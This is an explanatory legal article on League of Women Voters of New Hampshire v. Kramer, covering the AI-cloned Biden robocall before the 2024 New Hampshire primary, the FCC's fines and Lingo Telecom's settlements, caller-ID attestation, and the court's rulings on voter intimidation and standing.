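# League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer: the lawsuit over the fake Biden robocall

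## The January 2024 robocall and the lawsuit it prompted

*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* is a federal lawsuit over a robocall, an automated phone call that plays a recorded message. The recording used an artificial intelligence (AI) imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the robocall and admitted it a month later. In March 2024, two League of Women Voters organizations and three voters sued Kramer and companies that had carried the calls. The case ended in November 2025 with a judgment against him. Before the judgment, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates U.S. telephone service, fined Kramer $6 million, and he was acquitted in a state criminal prosecution.

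New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the country's first primary, so it voted on January 23 without the approval of the Democratic National Committee, which had put South Carolina first on its 2024 calendar. Because of that conflict, noted in the League of Women Voters' *Complaint* (2024), Biden's name was not on the ballot, and his supporters ran a write-in campaign.

### The recording

Kramer had worked on campaigns for more than twenty years, and automated calls were a large part of his business. In September 2023, he had already used an AI imitation of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice to call 300 likely Republican primary voters in South Carolina and ask whom they supported. According to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024), he later claimed that the imitation drew four times the response of a generic automated voice.

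According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), Kramer asked an associate in November 2023 whether he could make an AI recording of Biden, and the associate said yes. The order dates the script to January 19, 2024, but the emails point to the following day. According to investigators quoted in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, and the associate replied at 10:13 a.m. with two versions of the finished audio.

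The associate was Paul Carpenter, a magician who did freelance web and social media work. He used software from ElevenLabs, which sells voice generation to the public, and said the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father sent him $150 through the payment app Venmo. Starks (2024) stressed in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* that this took only an acquaintance, public software and $150. Kramer has said that Carpenter did not know how the recording would be used.

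Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's, to catch people's attention. The imitation Biden complained that Republicans were pushing nonpartisan and Democratic voters to take part in Tuesday's primary. The voice told listeners to save their vote for November, when Democrats up and down the ticket would need it, and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

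The advice to "save your vote" was false because a registered voter may vote in both the primary, which chooses a party's nominee, and the general election, which fills the office. The script implied, without quite stating, that voting in the primary would prevent someone from voting in the general election, and the FCC read it as telling people that they could not vote in both. The agency added that Kramer knew basic voting rules too well to believe that. The line about helping Trump, taken alone, is closer to ordinary campaign talk, though voters also heard it as the words of a president who had not said it. Whether any of this legally amounted to intimidation became the central dispute of the lawsuit.

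### From Kramer to the voter

On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a Texas company that leases dialing equipment and software to political clients, for a Sunday-night robocall of about 25,000 calls. He had been a customer since 2010. On Saturday he emailed a list of names and numbers in a file whose title referred to New Hampshire Democrats who had voted in the February 2020 primary. The audio followed about half an hour later. He wanted the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, finish by 8:45, and play to both live listeners and answering machines.

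Kramer also needed a number to display on recipients' phones. Displaying a number other than the caller's own is known as spoofing. He wanted a number with New Hampshire's 603 area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted it to belong to someone connected with the Biden write-in effort. In federal campaign finance filings he found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running Granite for America, a political committee behind that effort. On Sunday, without asking Sullivan, he told Voice Broadcasting to use her cell phone number. The phone account was in her husband's name, so his name appeared on the caller ID.

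Voice Broadcasting then suggested adding a way for people to opt out of further calls, which recorded calls of this kind need and the script lacked. With Kramer's agreement, the company added a closing line in a different voice, inviting listeners to press two or call Sullivan's number to be removed from the list, though Sullivan had no list. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reasonably inferred that Voice Broadcasting knew what was in the message and had noticed that it lacked an opt-out. Kramer had said in a radio interview that the company had no knowledge of what he was doing. That is hard to believe about the message itself, though the company may not have known his purpose.

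Life Corporation, an affiliate of Voice Broadcasting under common ownership and at the same address in Arlington, Texas, provided the services and equipment for dialing the calls. Life routed calls to Lingo Telecom, a Michigan phone company, which put them onto the public telephone network. Lingo gave them an A-level attestation, the highest rating in the system phone companies use to vouch for caller ID, although it had not checked whether Life had any right to Sullivan's number. The voters' own phone companies then delivered the calls to their homes.

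Sullivan learned of the robocall at about 6:17 p.m., when a man called to ask about the political call he had just received from her number. By around 8 p.m., she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She called one back and reached a woman who said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the call list. On Monday morning, Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office.

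### How many calls

Four figures circulate in the case, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 | Numbers Kramer planned to call | His booking with Voice Broadcasting |
| 9,581 | Calls dialed with Sullivan's number by 7:12 p.m. | Life's answer to an FCC subpoena |
| 3,978 | Calls that Lingo put onto the network | Lingo's call records, March 2024 |
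| 13,235 | Calls from Life with Sullivan's number that Lingo rated A-level | Lingo's later answer to the FCC, May 2024 |

The figures of 25,000 and 9,581 calls probably differ because the dialing stopped early. The last call went out at 7:12. If dialing began at 6:15 as ordered, the pace was nearly 170 calls a minute, and 25,000 calls would have taken about two and a half hours, which is the window Kramer had set.

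The FCC's own figure for Lingo is 3,978 calls. It appears in the *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine against the company based on only the 2,000 calls that FCC staff had verified. The plaintiffs later used a higher figure, 13,235, which Lingo itself had given the FCC on May 15, 2024. The commissioners adopted the notice eight days later, and the FCC left Lingo's figure out of the calculation because its staff had not had time to check it. Lingo's share of the calls cannot exceed Life's total of 9,581, so either that total was too low or Lingo was counting something broader, perhaps repeated attempts to connect the same call.

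Two errors in the court papers add to the confusion over the number of calls. One paragraph of the amended complaint swaps two digits, giving 9,851 instead of 9,581. In a footnote to a 2025 order, the judge wrote that the FCC had attributed all 9,581 calls to Lingo, which it had not. The evidence investigators gathered indicates that somewhat under 10,000 calls went out, about 4,000 of them through Lingo, though there is a real possibility that both numbers are low.

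### Kramer's admission and his explanation

News outlets were reporting on the fake call by Monday morning. Kramer texted Carpenter a link to one of the stories with the message "Shhhhhhh," told him by phone that nobody could trace a spoofed call, and asked him to delete their emails. Carpenter instead went to NBC News in February, after learning that the state had opened a criminal investigation. NBC named Kramer on February 23, and two days later he issued a statement admitting he was behind the calls.

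Kramer said he had arranged the robocall to show how easily one person could misuse AI in a campaign and to force regulators to act. Consultants, corporations and political committees had been asking him to do this sort of work, and he was sick of it. He put his costs at $500 and the value of the effect at $5 million. In the radio interview, he compared himself to a tester who slips through airport security to expose its flaws. He told investigators he would not apologize to the people who got the call.

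Kramer's conduct in the weeks before the statement does not fit this account well. Reporters had exposed the voice as fake within a day, so the public had already been alerted to the danger he says he wanted to expose, yet he spent those weeks hiding his part in the call. He may also have had a political interest. The campaign of Representative Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary, paid Kramer's firm $259,946 in December 2023 and January 2024. Kramer said that the contract was to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, that the campaign knew nothing about the Biden call, and that he had acted only on his own behalf.

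Mark Herring, a former attorney general of Virginia who represented the plaintiffs, argued in New Hampshire Public Radio's report *League of Women Voters sues those involved in robocalls sent to NH residents* that whatever Kramer's reasons, he meant to keep people from voting by making them afraid of losing their right to vote. The argument has some merit, because a demonstration that a cloned voice can mislead voters only works if some of them believe it.

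### The plaintiffs and their complaint

The League of Women Voters is a nonpartisan civic organization that registers voters and informs them about elections. Its national body, with over 70,000 members, and its New Hampshire affiliate, with about 300, were plaintiffs. They alleged that the calls had forced them to spend staff time and money warning and reassuring voters.

The three individual plaintiffs were Nancy Marashio of New London, James Fieseher, a doctor in Dover, and Patricia Gingrich of Barrington. Each got the call on a home landline on the evening of January 21. Marashio thought the voice sounded like Biden but could not make sense of what he was saying. Fieseher assumed at first that the Biden campaign was calling, listened for 15 to 20 seconds, and hung up once he realized the voice was urging him not to vote. Gingrich, who chaired the Barrington Democrats, knew the message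 was fake. All three voted in the primary. Another recipient, Gail Huntley, who did not join the suit, thought the voice was Biden's and that someone had used his words out of context.

The plaintiffs sued Kramer, Life and Lingo in the federal district court in New Hampshire on March 14, 2024. They then believed that Kramer had hired Life directly. On May 28, after the FCC had set out its findings against Kramer, they filed an amended complaint that added Voice Broadcasting and described each company's role more specifically. It alleged that Voice Broadcasting had sent out the calls after having a chance to review the message, that Life had claimed a right to Sullivan's number that it did not have, and that Lingo had falsely vouched for the number.

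Both versions made the same four claims.

- **Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965** forbids anyone, private citizens included, to intimidate, threaten or coerce a person for voting or trying to vote. It covers attempts as well, which mattered for three plaintiffs who had seen through the call and voted.
- **The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)** restricts calls to home lines that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior consent. The FCC confirmed on February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the calls, that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Federal rules exempt some noncommercial calls, but the plaintiffs argued that callers who faked both their identity and their opt-out line could not rely on the exemption.
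- **New Hampshire's RSA 664:14-a** requires a prerecorded political message to disclose, within its first 30 seconds, whom the call is for and who is paying for it.
- **New Hampshire's RSA 664:14-b** forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a call comes from if it supports or opposes a candidate or party, or contains information about one. The plaintiffs pointed to two misrepresentations, Biden's voice and Sullivan's number.

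The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the defendants' conduct unlawful and to issue permanent nationwide orders against all of them. Free Speech For People (2024), a nonprofit whose lawyers helped lead the case, announced that the suit would stop the defendants from making AI robocalls that impersonate American politicians. The complaint sought a broader ban, covering AI robocalls that impersonate any person without that person's written consent, spoofed calls and texts, and any mass communication that broke state or federal law. The amended complaint also sought to make Voice Broadcasting and Life adopt procedures for checking a client's right to use the phone number shown to recipients and for catching unlawful voice cloning, and to make Lingo improve its checks on its customers and its attestations.

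The statutory damages available were small, at most $7,500 for one call to one voter. In the *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained that the TCPA provides $500 for each violation, each of the two state laws provides $1,000, and a court can triple these amounts for knowing or willful conduct. The plaintiffs also sought punitive damages, in an amount to be set at trial, and attorneys' fees.

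## The FCC's fines and Lingo Telecom's two settlements

The FCC brought its own cases over the robocall, under rules that the plaintiffs in the League's lawsuit had not used. It accused Kramer of violating the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Lingo was accused of breaking a rule that requires phone companies to vouch digitally for caller ID through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. On May 23, 2024, the commissioners proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo.

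The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits spoofing with bad intent regardless of the message, so neither case depended on the AI voice. The FCC did, however, treat the cloned voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent.

### The ruling on AI voices

In February 2024, the FCC unanimously confirmed that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices. It did so in a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law without adding a new rule. The commissioners reasoned that a cloned voice can convince people that someone they trust wants them to do something. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said the ruling gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

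The ruling probably made little difference to the legal status of the New Hampshire call, because Kramer's message was a recording and the TCPA covers prerecorded voices however they are made. The ruling matters more for AI systems that talk live with the person who answers.

In August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers make automated calls to cellphones, including calls in AI voices, without prior consent. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, warned that approval could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices before the November elections. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The request did not cover calls to landlines,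 where the three voters in the League's lawsuit got the Biden call.

### How caller ID attestation works

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that first puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature, which travels with the call to the company that delivers it. The name comes from two technical standards, "Secure Telephone Identity Revisited" and "Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs." Congress required the system in a 2019 law, and phone companies generally had to have it working on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021. The signature includes one of three ratings, called attestations.

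| Rating | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, it can identify the customer, and it has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but it has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as with many calls from abroad |

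A rating helps companies further along the call's route decide how far to trust the displayed number. It does not block the call or indicate whether the message is true.

### What Lingo did wrong

Lingo explained its practice in answers to an FCC subpoena. The consent decree it later filed with the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire summarizes those answers. Lingo gave a customer's calls an A when it had assigned the customer's phone numbers, which was sound because its own records tied the numbers to the customer. But some customers also bought a type of internet connection that let them display numbers from other carriers. Lingo gave calls showing those numbers an A too, if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their right to the numbers.

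Life had given Lingo such a certification. Lingo also relied on its past research into Life and on 16 years of Life's calling patterns. It took no further steps to check whether Life's customers could use the number. Sullivan's number was on a U.S. Cellular account, so Lingo's own records did not connect the number to anyone in the chain.

Under the standard's definitions, the calls qualified for a B at best. Lingo could fairly say that it knew Life from their long dealings, but those dealings could not establish Life's right to use a particular number. In effect, Lingo presented Life's assurance as its own. When it announced the proposed fines, the FCC (2024) said the A rating had made other phone companies less likely to detect the spoofing.

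The FCC acted against Lingo well before it proposed a fine. An industry group that traces suspicious calls found that Lingo had put some of the robocalls onto the network, and on February 6, 2024, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying unlawful robocalls. The agency also told all other U.S. phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without legal risk if it failed to act effectively within 48 hours. This was arguably a bigger threat to Lingo than the fine, because its business is passing calls to other networks.

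### The $6 million fine against Kramer

Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice proposing his fine, but he never gave a substantive answer. The commissioners adopted the forfeiture order, the final decision imposing the fine, on September 26, 2024, and released it four days later. The order's findings rest on emails, call records and Kramer's own interviews, and he did not contest them.

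The FCC could easily show that Kramer knew the caller ID was false, because he had picked the number and told Voice Broadcasting to use it. The FCC also had to show intent. It started from the traditional legal definition of fraud, which requires a false statement of an important fact, knowledge that it is false, an intent to deceive, and a victim who acts on it. The Truth in Caller ID Act does not require a victim who acts on the false statement, so the FCC did not have to find a voter who believed the call and stayed home.

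The FCC counted the cloned voice, the advice to save one's vote and the use of Sullivan's number as false statements. It concluded that Kramer knew they were false because he had designed the deception.

The FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm both voters and Sullivan. It had long treated unwanted return calls to the real owner of a spoofed number as a harm under the act, and Sullivan spent that evening and the whole next day trying to correct the false information. Kramer told investigators that automated calls always draw responses, including complaints, and that he chose Sullivan because she had media contacts and he knew she would "blow it up." That remark gives some support to his claim that he wanted publicity, but it does not help him under the act, because someone who deceives voters for publicity still intends to deceive them.

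To set the amount, the FCC started with $1,000 per call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it to $2,000 because it judged the violations intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. It then multiplied that by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, out of 9,581. The same rate for every call would have come to about $19 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call. The FCC said it counts only a sample in such cases because checking every call takes time and a sample can yield a large enough penalty.

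Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the order, though he had approved the proposed fine in May. The order does not give his reasons, but he was probably responding to *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in such cases.

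Simington then dissented from fines over children's television rules and vowed to oppose every monetary forfeiture until the FCC "formally determines the bounds of its enforcement authority," according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). A spokesperson cited his August statement as the reason for other dissents he had left unexplained, according to Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures*. His vote in Kramer's case therefore probably reflected doubts about the FCC's power to fine anyone and had little to do with what Kramer did.

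### Lingo's consent decree with the FCC

Lingo settled with the FCC on August 21, 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine, in four installments over a year. It admitted the facts about its rating practice, but only for the purposes of the decree and FCC civil enforcement, and it did not admit breaking any rule. In return, the FCC closed its investigation and agreed not to open a new case on the same facts unless new evidence emerged.

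The FCC consent decree also imposed a compliance plan.

- **A-level attestation.** Lingo may give a call an A only if Lingo itself provided the number to the caller.
- **Customer checks.** Before selling the type of connection Life used, Lingo must collect and document a business's legal name, place of formation, good standing, address, phone number and line of work. It must also confirm that the person placing the order has authority to do so, and that no court or agency has issued a final ruling against the business for illegal robocalls. Individuals face a shorter list.
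- **Upstream providers.** Before carrying calls for another phone company, Lingo must make the same business checks. It must also confirm that the company has a current filing in the FCC's database of robocall prevention plans, has answered tracing requests on time for the past year, bans unlawful traffic in its contracts, and has ways to make its clients and staff follow the robocall rules.
- **Payment.** Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.
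- **Staff.** Lingo had 30 days to appoint a senior manager as compliance officer and distribute a compliance manual, and 60 days to train the relevant employees, with annual training after that.
- **Deadlines and reports.** The new operating procedures, including the limit on A ratings, took effect within 90 days. Lingo must report any violation within 15 days of discovering it and file regular compliance reports. The plan runs for three years, to August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each violation.

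The limit on A ratings would have mattered most in January 2024, because it would have ruled out an A for Sullivan's number, whatever Life had certified. The calls could still have gone through with a B rating. The customer checks would probably have changed less, because Life was an established business that Lingo had served for 16 years, and the checks do not cover a customer's own clients, such as Kramer.

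### Why the League still wanted a court order

The plaintiffs had asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind Lingo while the lawsuit continued. Lingo argued that the FCC consent decree reduced the need for one, and that the FCC's choice to pursue only a caller ID violation weakened the plaintiffs' other claims.

The plaintiffs answered on August 30 in the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024). Their best point was that Lingo had until November 19, two weeks after the presidential election, to put its new procedures in place, while North Carolina was due to start mailing ballots within seven days. Thousands or even millions of calls could also go out in the 15 days Lingo had to report a violation. They added that the FCC's silence on the Voting Rights Act and New Hampshire election law proved nothing, since Lingo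 had cited no authority showing that the agency could enforce either.

The plaintiffs had less support for calling Lingo's compliance program "non-existent." Lingo agreed to write a manual and train staff, which suggests that it had no manual or training, but the decree describes the new procedures as additions to existing measures. The court denied the injunction.

### Lingo's exit from the lawsuit

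Lingo's second settlement ended the League's claims against it on March 26, 2025. The League of Women Voters' one-sentence *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025) bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims against Lingo again. Neither side paid the other's costs or fees.

The stipulation includes no compliance terms, payment or admission, and it mentions no private agreement, though the parties could have made one. Judging by the filing alone, the plaintiffs got nothing from Lingo beyond what the FCC had already obtained. The FCC remained responsible for enforcing the compliance plan.

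### Whether Lingo's conduct changed

Two weeks later, on April 9, 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general called the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force accused Lingo of still carrying suspected illegal robocalls. Its *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025) followed a first warning in November 2023, before the Biden call. Since that warning, the industry tracing group had sent Lingo more than 105 notices about suspicious calls, on top of hundreds in earlier years. Some of those 105 notices may predate the FCC consent decree, so the total cannot show whether the problem eased afterward.

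A monitoring company identified 120 suspicious calls that passed through Lingo in the six months before the letter, 91% of them to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. Lingo gave all 120 a C rating, which meant that it had received them unsigned from another company. These calls are a poor test of whether Lingo had improved since the false A ratings of January 2024, because the decree's limit on A ratings covers only calls that Lingo itself puts onto the network, as it did with the Biden calls.

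It is unclear whether Lingo stopped giving false A ratings, but the sample is more informative about Lingo's checks on the companies that send it traffic. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force acknowledged that Lingo had a duty to sign calls that arrived unsigned, but argued that continuing to accept such calls from companies that should have signed them was evidence of Lingo's culpability. The sample is small, and part of the six months fell before the decree's procedures were due. Still, there is little sign that the settlement had stopped suspicious calls from reaching the public through Lingo.

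### Whether Kramer has to pay

The forfeiture order gave Kramer 30 days to pay, after which the FCC could refer the case to the Justice Department. More than a year later he was still refusing to pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). As of early December 2026, there is no known record of a payment or a Justice Department collection suit, though a suit could have gone unreported.

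A Supreme Court decision has since made it easier for Kramer to keep refusing to pay. AT&T and Verizon had paid FCC fines of roughly $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, then challenged the fines as violations of their right to a jury trial. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, while another ruled against Verizon. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided on June 4, 2026, eight of the nine justices sided with the FCC, but they did so because its forfeiture orders do not oblige anyone to pay.

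Chief Justice John Roberts explained that the FCC cannot seize property to collect a fine, that unpaid fines carry no interest or late penalties, and that the agency cannot hold an unpaid fine against the recipient in its other proceedings. The government can collect only if the Justice Department sues and wins a new trial, where a jury is available and the FCC's findings carry no weight. The SEC penalties in *Jarkesy* were different because the SEC could take the money from wages or tax refunds without a jury deciding the facts. Because the FCC's fines are not binding on their own, the agency may keep issuing them without a jury, which largely resolves the doubt behind Simington's dissents.

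The ruling does not mention Kramer, but its reasoning should apply to him because the FCC fined him through the same notice procedure. Lingo's smaller penalty is harder to challenge legally because Lingo agreed that its $1 million was a debt to the government, accepted interest on late payments, and gave up its right to a new trial if the government went to court to enforce the decree.

The Justice Department has until late September 2029, five years from the forfeiture order, to sue Kramer, but it does not have to. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now decline to pay FCC fines and wait to see whether the department sues, and that the department may not pursue some cases because of limited resources or other priorities. If it sued Kramer, the department would have to prove the spoofing and his intent from scratch, but it could use his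 emails and the recorded interview in which he called his use of Sullivan's number "a deliberate move by me."

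## The court's rulings on intimidation, standing and who may sue

The plaintiffs requested a preliminary injunction in April 2024 and filed an amended request in June. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc held a hearing on July 31 and recommended on September 19 that District Judge Steven McAuliffe deny the request. McAuliffe denied it on March 27, 2025, nearly five months after the presidential election the plaintiffs had hoped to protect.

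One day earlier, McAuliffe had refused to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life. The plaintiffs did not get a temporary order, but their case could continue.

### The preliminary injunction

To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show, among other things, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later cannot repair. In her report and recommendation for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Saint-Marc saw little risk of another fake call from these defendants. Kramer was under indictment in four counties and faced the FCC's proposed fine, Life had stopped working with him, and Lingo had signed the FCC consent decree. The plaintiffs had also offered no evidence that the defendants made fake robocalls in New Hampshire's September 10 state primary.

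Saint-Marc added that the three voters had recognized one fake and would be better prepared for another. The League's New Hampshire affiliate expected to spend several hundred dollars and extra volunteer hours on its response, and Saint-Marc thought damages could cover such costs.

The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Objections to Magistrate Judge's Report and Recommendation* (League of Women Voters of New Hampshire, 2024) that money could not restore time taken from registering voters just before an election. They relied on a 2020 robocall case from New York, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, in which a judge found irreparable harm because a civil rights group had diverted effort from its work on the census. Lingo Telecom (2024) answered that the census had ended before that judge ruled, so the group had lost its chance for good. The League, it argued, had been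 free to register voters for the nine months since the Biden call. Lingo also pointed out that the plaintiffs had waited nearly two months to sue and another six weeks to seek an injunction.

The League was right that it is hard to put a dollar value on lost registration time. It had less evidence that it would lose such time again, mainly Lingo's record of carrying other illegal robocalls.

The proposed order's wording was also a problem. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, because anyone who violates it can be penalized for contempt. The plaintiffs had not defined "AI-generated" or "spoofed." Their proposed ban on spoofing exempted calls made with the written consent of the person "upon whose half" the message went out. Even if "half" was a typo for "behalf," the phrase could refer to either the person being impersonated or the client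 paying for the call. Another term would have required the defendants to obey all applicable laws without naming any.

Lingo added that it could not lawfully listen to its customers' calls to check for AI voices, and that spoofing is often legal. The plaintiffs said the companies only needed better internal controls, but their draft order did not require them.

Saint-Marc had also concluded that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order about future conduct. In his final denial for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, McAuliffe rejected her conclusion about the League, writing that the complaint "plausibly (if barely)" alleged enough. The judges disagreed less than this suggests, because Saint-Marc had asked whether future injury was likely, while McAuliffe asked whether the complaint described an injury at all. He agreed with her about the vague wording and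 about irreparable harm, accepting that the plaintiffs had not shown a need for immediate protection.

### The motion to dismiss

On March 26, 2025, Judge McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled on a motion to dismiss from Voice Broadcasting and Life (2025 DNH 042). At that stage, a judge takes the complaint's factual claims as true and decides only whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. Some of McAuliffe's language is emphatic, but he did not find that either company had broken the law. The plaintiffs would have had to prove that at trial, but the companies settled first. In places, the ruling mistakenly calls the January primary a "September" primary.

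### Whether false information can be a threat

Section 11(b) does not mention lies. The companies argued that the call was at most misinformation and therefore did not break the law.

McAuliffe relied on the *Wohl* litigation, which produced three main rulings between 2020 and 2023. In that case, thousands of voters received a robocall claiming that voting by mail would expose their personal information, which the police, debt collectors and a mandatory vaccination program could then use against them. The speaker claimed to represent a civil rights organization, and the callers targeted Black voters. The New York court first ordered the defendants to send a corrective robocall and eventually held that they had violated Section 11(b).

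Under the *Wohl* test, a message is intimidating if a reasonable recipient who knows the context would take it as a threat of injury meant to deter voting. The injury can be physical, but it can also be legal trouble, financial loss or the exposure of private information.

McAuliffe found two threats of this kind in the Biden call. One was that voting in the primary would cancel or weaken a person's vote in November, which he classed as a legal consequence. The other was that voting would hurt Biden's chances of re-election. He concluded that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an attempt to intimidate voters, which was enough.

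The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a nonprofit focused on free speech and elections, argued the contrary view in a brief supporting dismissal. It said a reasonable voter knows that people can vote in both the primary and the general election, and would take the message to mean that a Democratic vote would count for more in November. It also noted that other parts of the Voting Rights Act expressly ban certain false statements, which suggests that Congress treated lying and threatening as different offenses. In a dispute over absentee ballots in Albany, another New York federal court had rejected a Section 11(b) claim because the evidence showed trickery but no compulsion.

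The US Department of Justice sided with the plaintiffs on the legal question in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), a filing that gives the government's view without making it a party. The department argued that a deceptive call violates Section 11(b) if it would intimidate a reasonable voter. It listed features that make intimidation more likely, including a warning of bad consequences, a trusted speaker, and timing that leaves little chance for a correction. The Biden call had all three, though not the racial targeting in *Wohl*, which the department considered relevant but not required.

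*Wohl* supports McAuliffe's result, though the comparison is loose. People who believed the Biden call had reason to fear losing a vote, rather than being arrested as in *Wohl*. That is still a serious loss, and a voter who heard the warning in what sounded like the president's voice might well have stayed home. The line about Trump is much weaker as a threat, and the claim could have survived without it. If that line were intimidation, Section 11(b) would cover a great deal of ordinary political speech.

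McAuliffe's ruling did not address the foundation's free-speech concern. The US Department of Justice had argued that Section 11(b) regulates conduct and that, even if the First Amendment applied, the law was narrow enough to survive because it protects the right to vote.

The foundation also argued that the Democratic primary was not a real election because the national party had called it "meaningless" and the state party chose its delegates by other means. McAuliffe did not discuss this argument either, but it is probably weak. The Voting Rights Act defines voting to include action needed to make a vote effective in "any primary," and New Hampshire held this one under state law and counted the ballots.

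Voice Broadcasting and Life also argued that Kramer alone was responsible for the message and that the complaint did not show they knew its contents. McAuliffe pointed to the opt-out line that Voice Broadcasting had suggested. That suggestion is little evidence of what Life knew, but he let the claim proceed against both companies, which the plaintiffs had alleged were effectively one.

### Voters who saw through the call

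The companies argued that Marashio, Fieseher and Gingrich had no standing because they had recognized the fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe answered that they were still the targets of an unlawful attempt, and that the people behind it were not excused just because it was "clumsy and unsuccessful."

This reasoning addresses whether someone broke the law more fully than whether the voters were hurt. Federal courts require a real injury even when Congress has banned the conduct, and the foundation argued that brief confusion or annoyance was not enough. McAuliffe followed the *Wohl* court in treating the attempt itself as the injury. The voters had a stronger argument for standing under the TCPA, because many courts have accepted that an unwanted automated call invades a person's privacy at home. That claim does not depend on whether the person believed the message.

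### The League's own injury

An organization can sue over harm to itself, but the Supreme Court made that harder in June 2024. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, medical associations challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. They said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education in response. The Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose the action it is challenging.

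The justices distinguished an older case, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). In that case, a landlord had lied to a housing group's Black employees about which apartments were available. The group could sue because the lies directly interfered with its counseling service.

The League said it had diverted staff and money to write an alert for its voter information website, train employees to track fake robocalls, and help confused voters. McAuliffe called the League's standing "a much closer call" than the voters', but decided that the League was more like the housing group because it was suing over private, unlawful conduct, not a government policy it disliked, and that conduct had interfered with its core work of advising voters and combating voter suppression.

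This reasoning has two problems. First, the landlord in *Havens* lied to the housing group itself, while Kramer's call went to voters. Second, if combating voter suppression is one of the League's core activities, almost any attempt at suppression would give it a right to sue, which is close to what the Supreme Court had just rejected. The foundation made the related point that the League already educated voters and would be preparing for AI robocalls whoever made them.

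The League's best argument was that false information about how voting works makes it harder to give voters accurate advice, much as the landlord's lies made it harder to advise renters. The lawsuit did not depend on this argument, because a claim can go ahead if at least one plaintiff has standing to bring it.

### Calling platforms and the political-call exemption

The TCPA makes it unlawful to "initiate" certain recorded calls, and Voice Broadcasting and Life said they had not initiated any. Congress did not define the word, but in 2013 the FCC interpreted it to mean taking the steps necessary to physically place a call. In 2015, the agency added that someone can also be liable if they were so involved in a particular call that they should be treated as having initiated it. Relevant facts include whether a company willfully helped a client use fraudulent caller ID, and whether it knowingly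 let clients use its platform for unlawful calls.

McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that neither company had initiated the calls. He noted that the plaintiffs might prove otherwise, because the FCC had written that Voice Broadcasting "initiated" 9,581 of them. Even if the companies had not initiated the calls, they could be liable if they knew enough about them and were involved enough in them. The complaint alleged that Voice Broadcasting used spoofing technology to hide its clients' identities, and that it knew the message and the displayed number well enough to propose the opt-out line. McAuliffe found these allegations sufficient for the claim to continue.

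McAuliffe also cited the FCC's view that a seller can be liable for calls its telemarketers make on its behalf. That principle applies better to Kramer than to the platforms he hired. The case against the platforms therefore rested mainly on the 2015 standard, which depends heavily on what a company knew.

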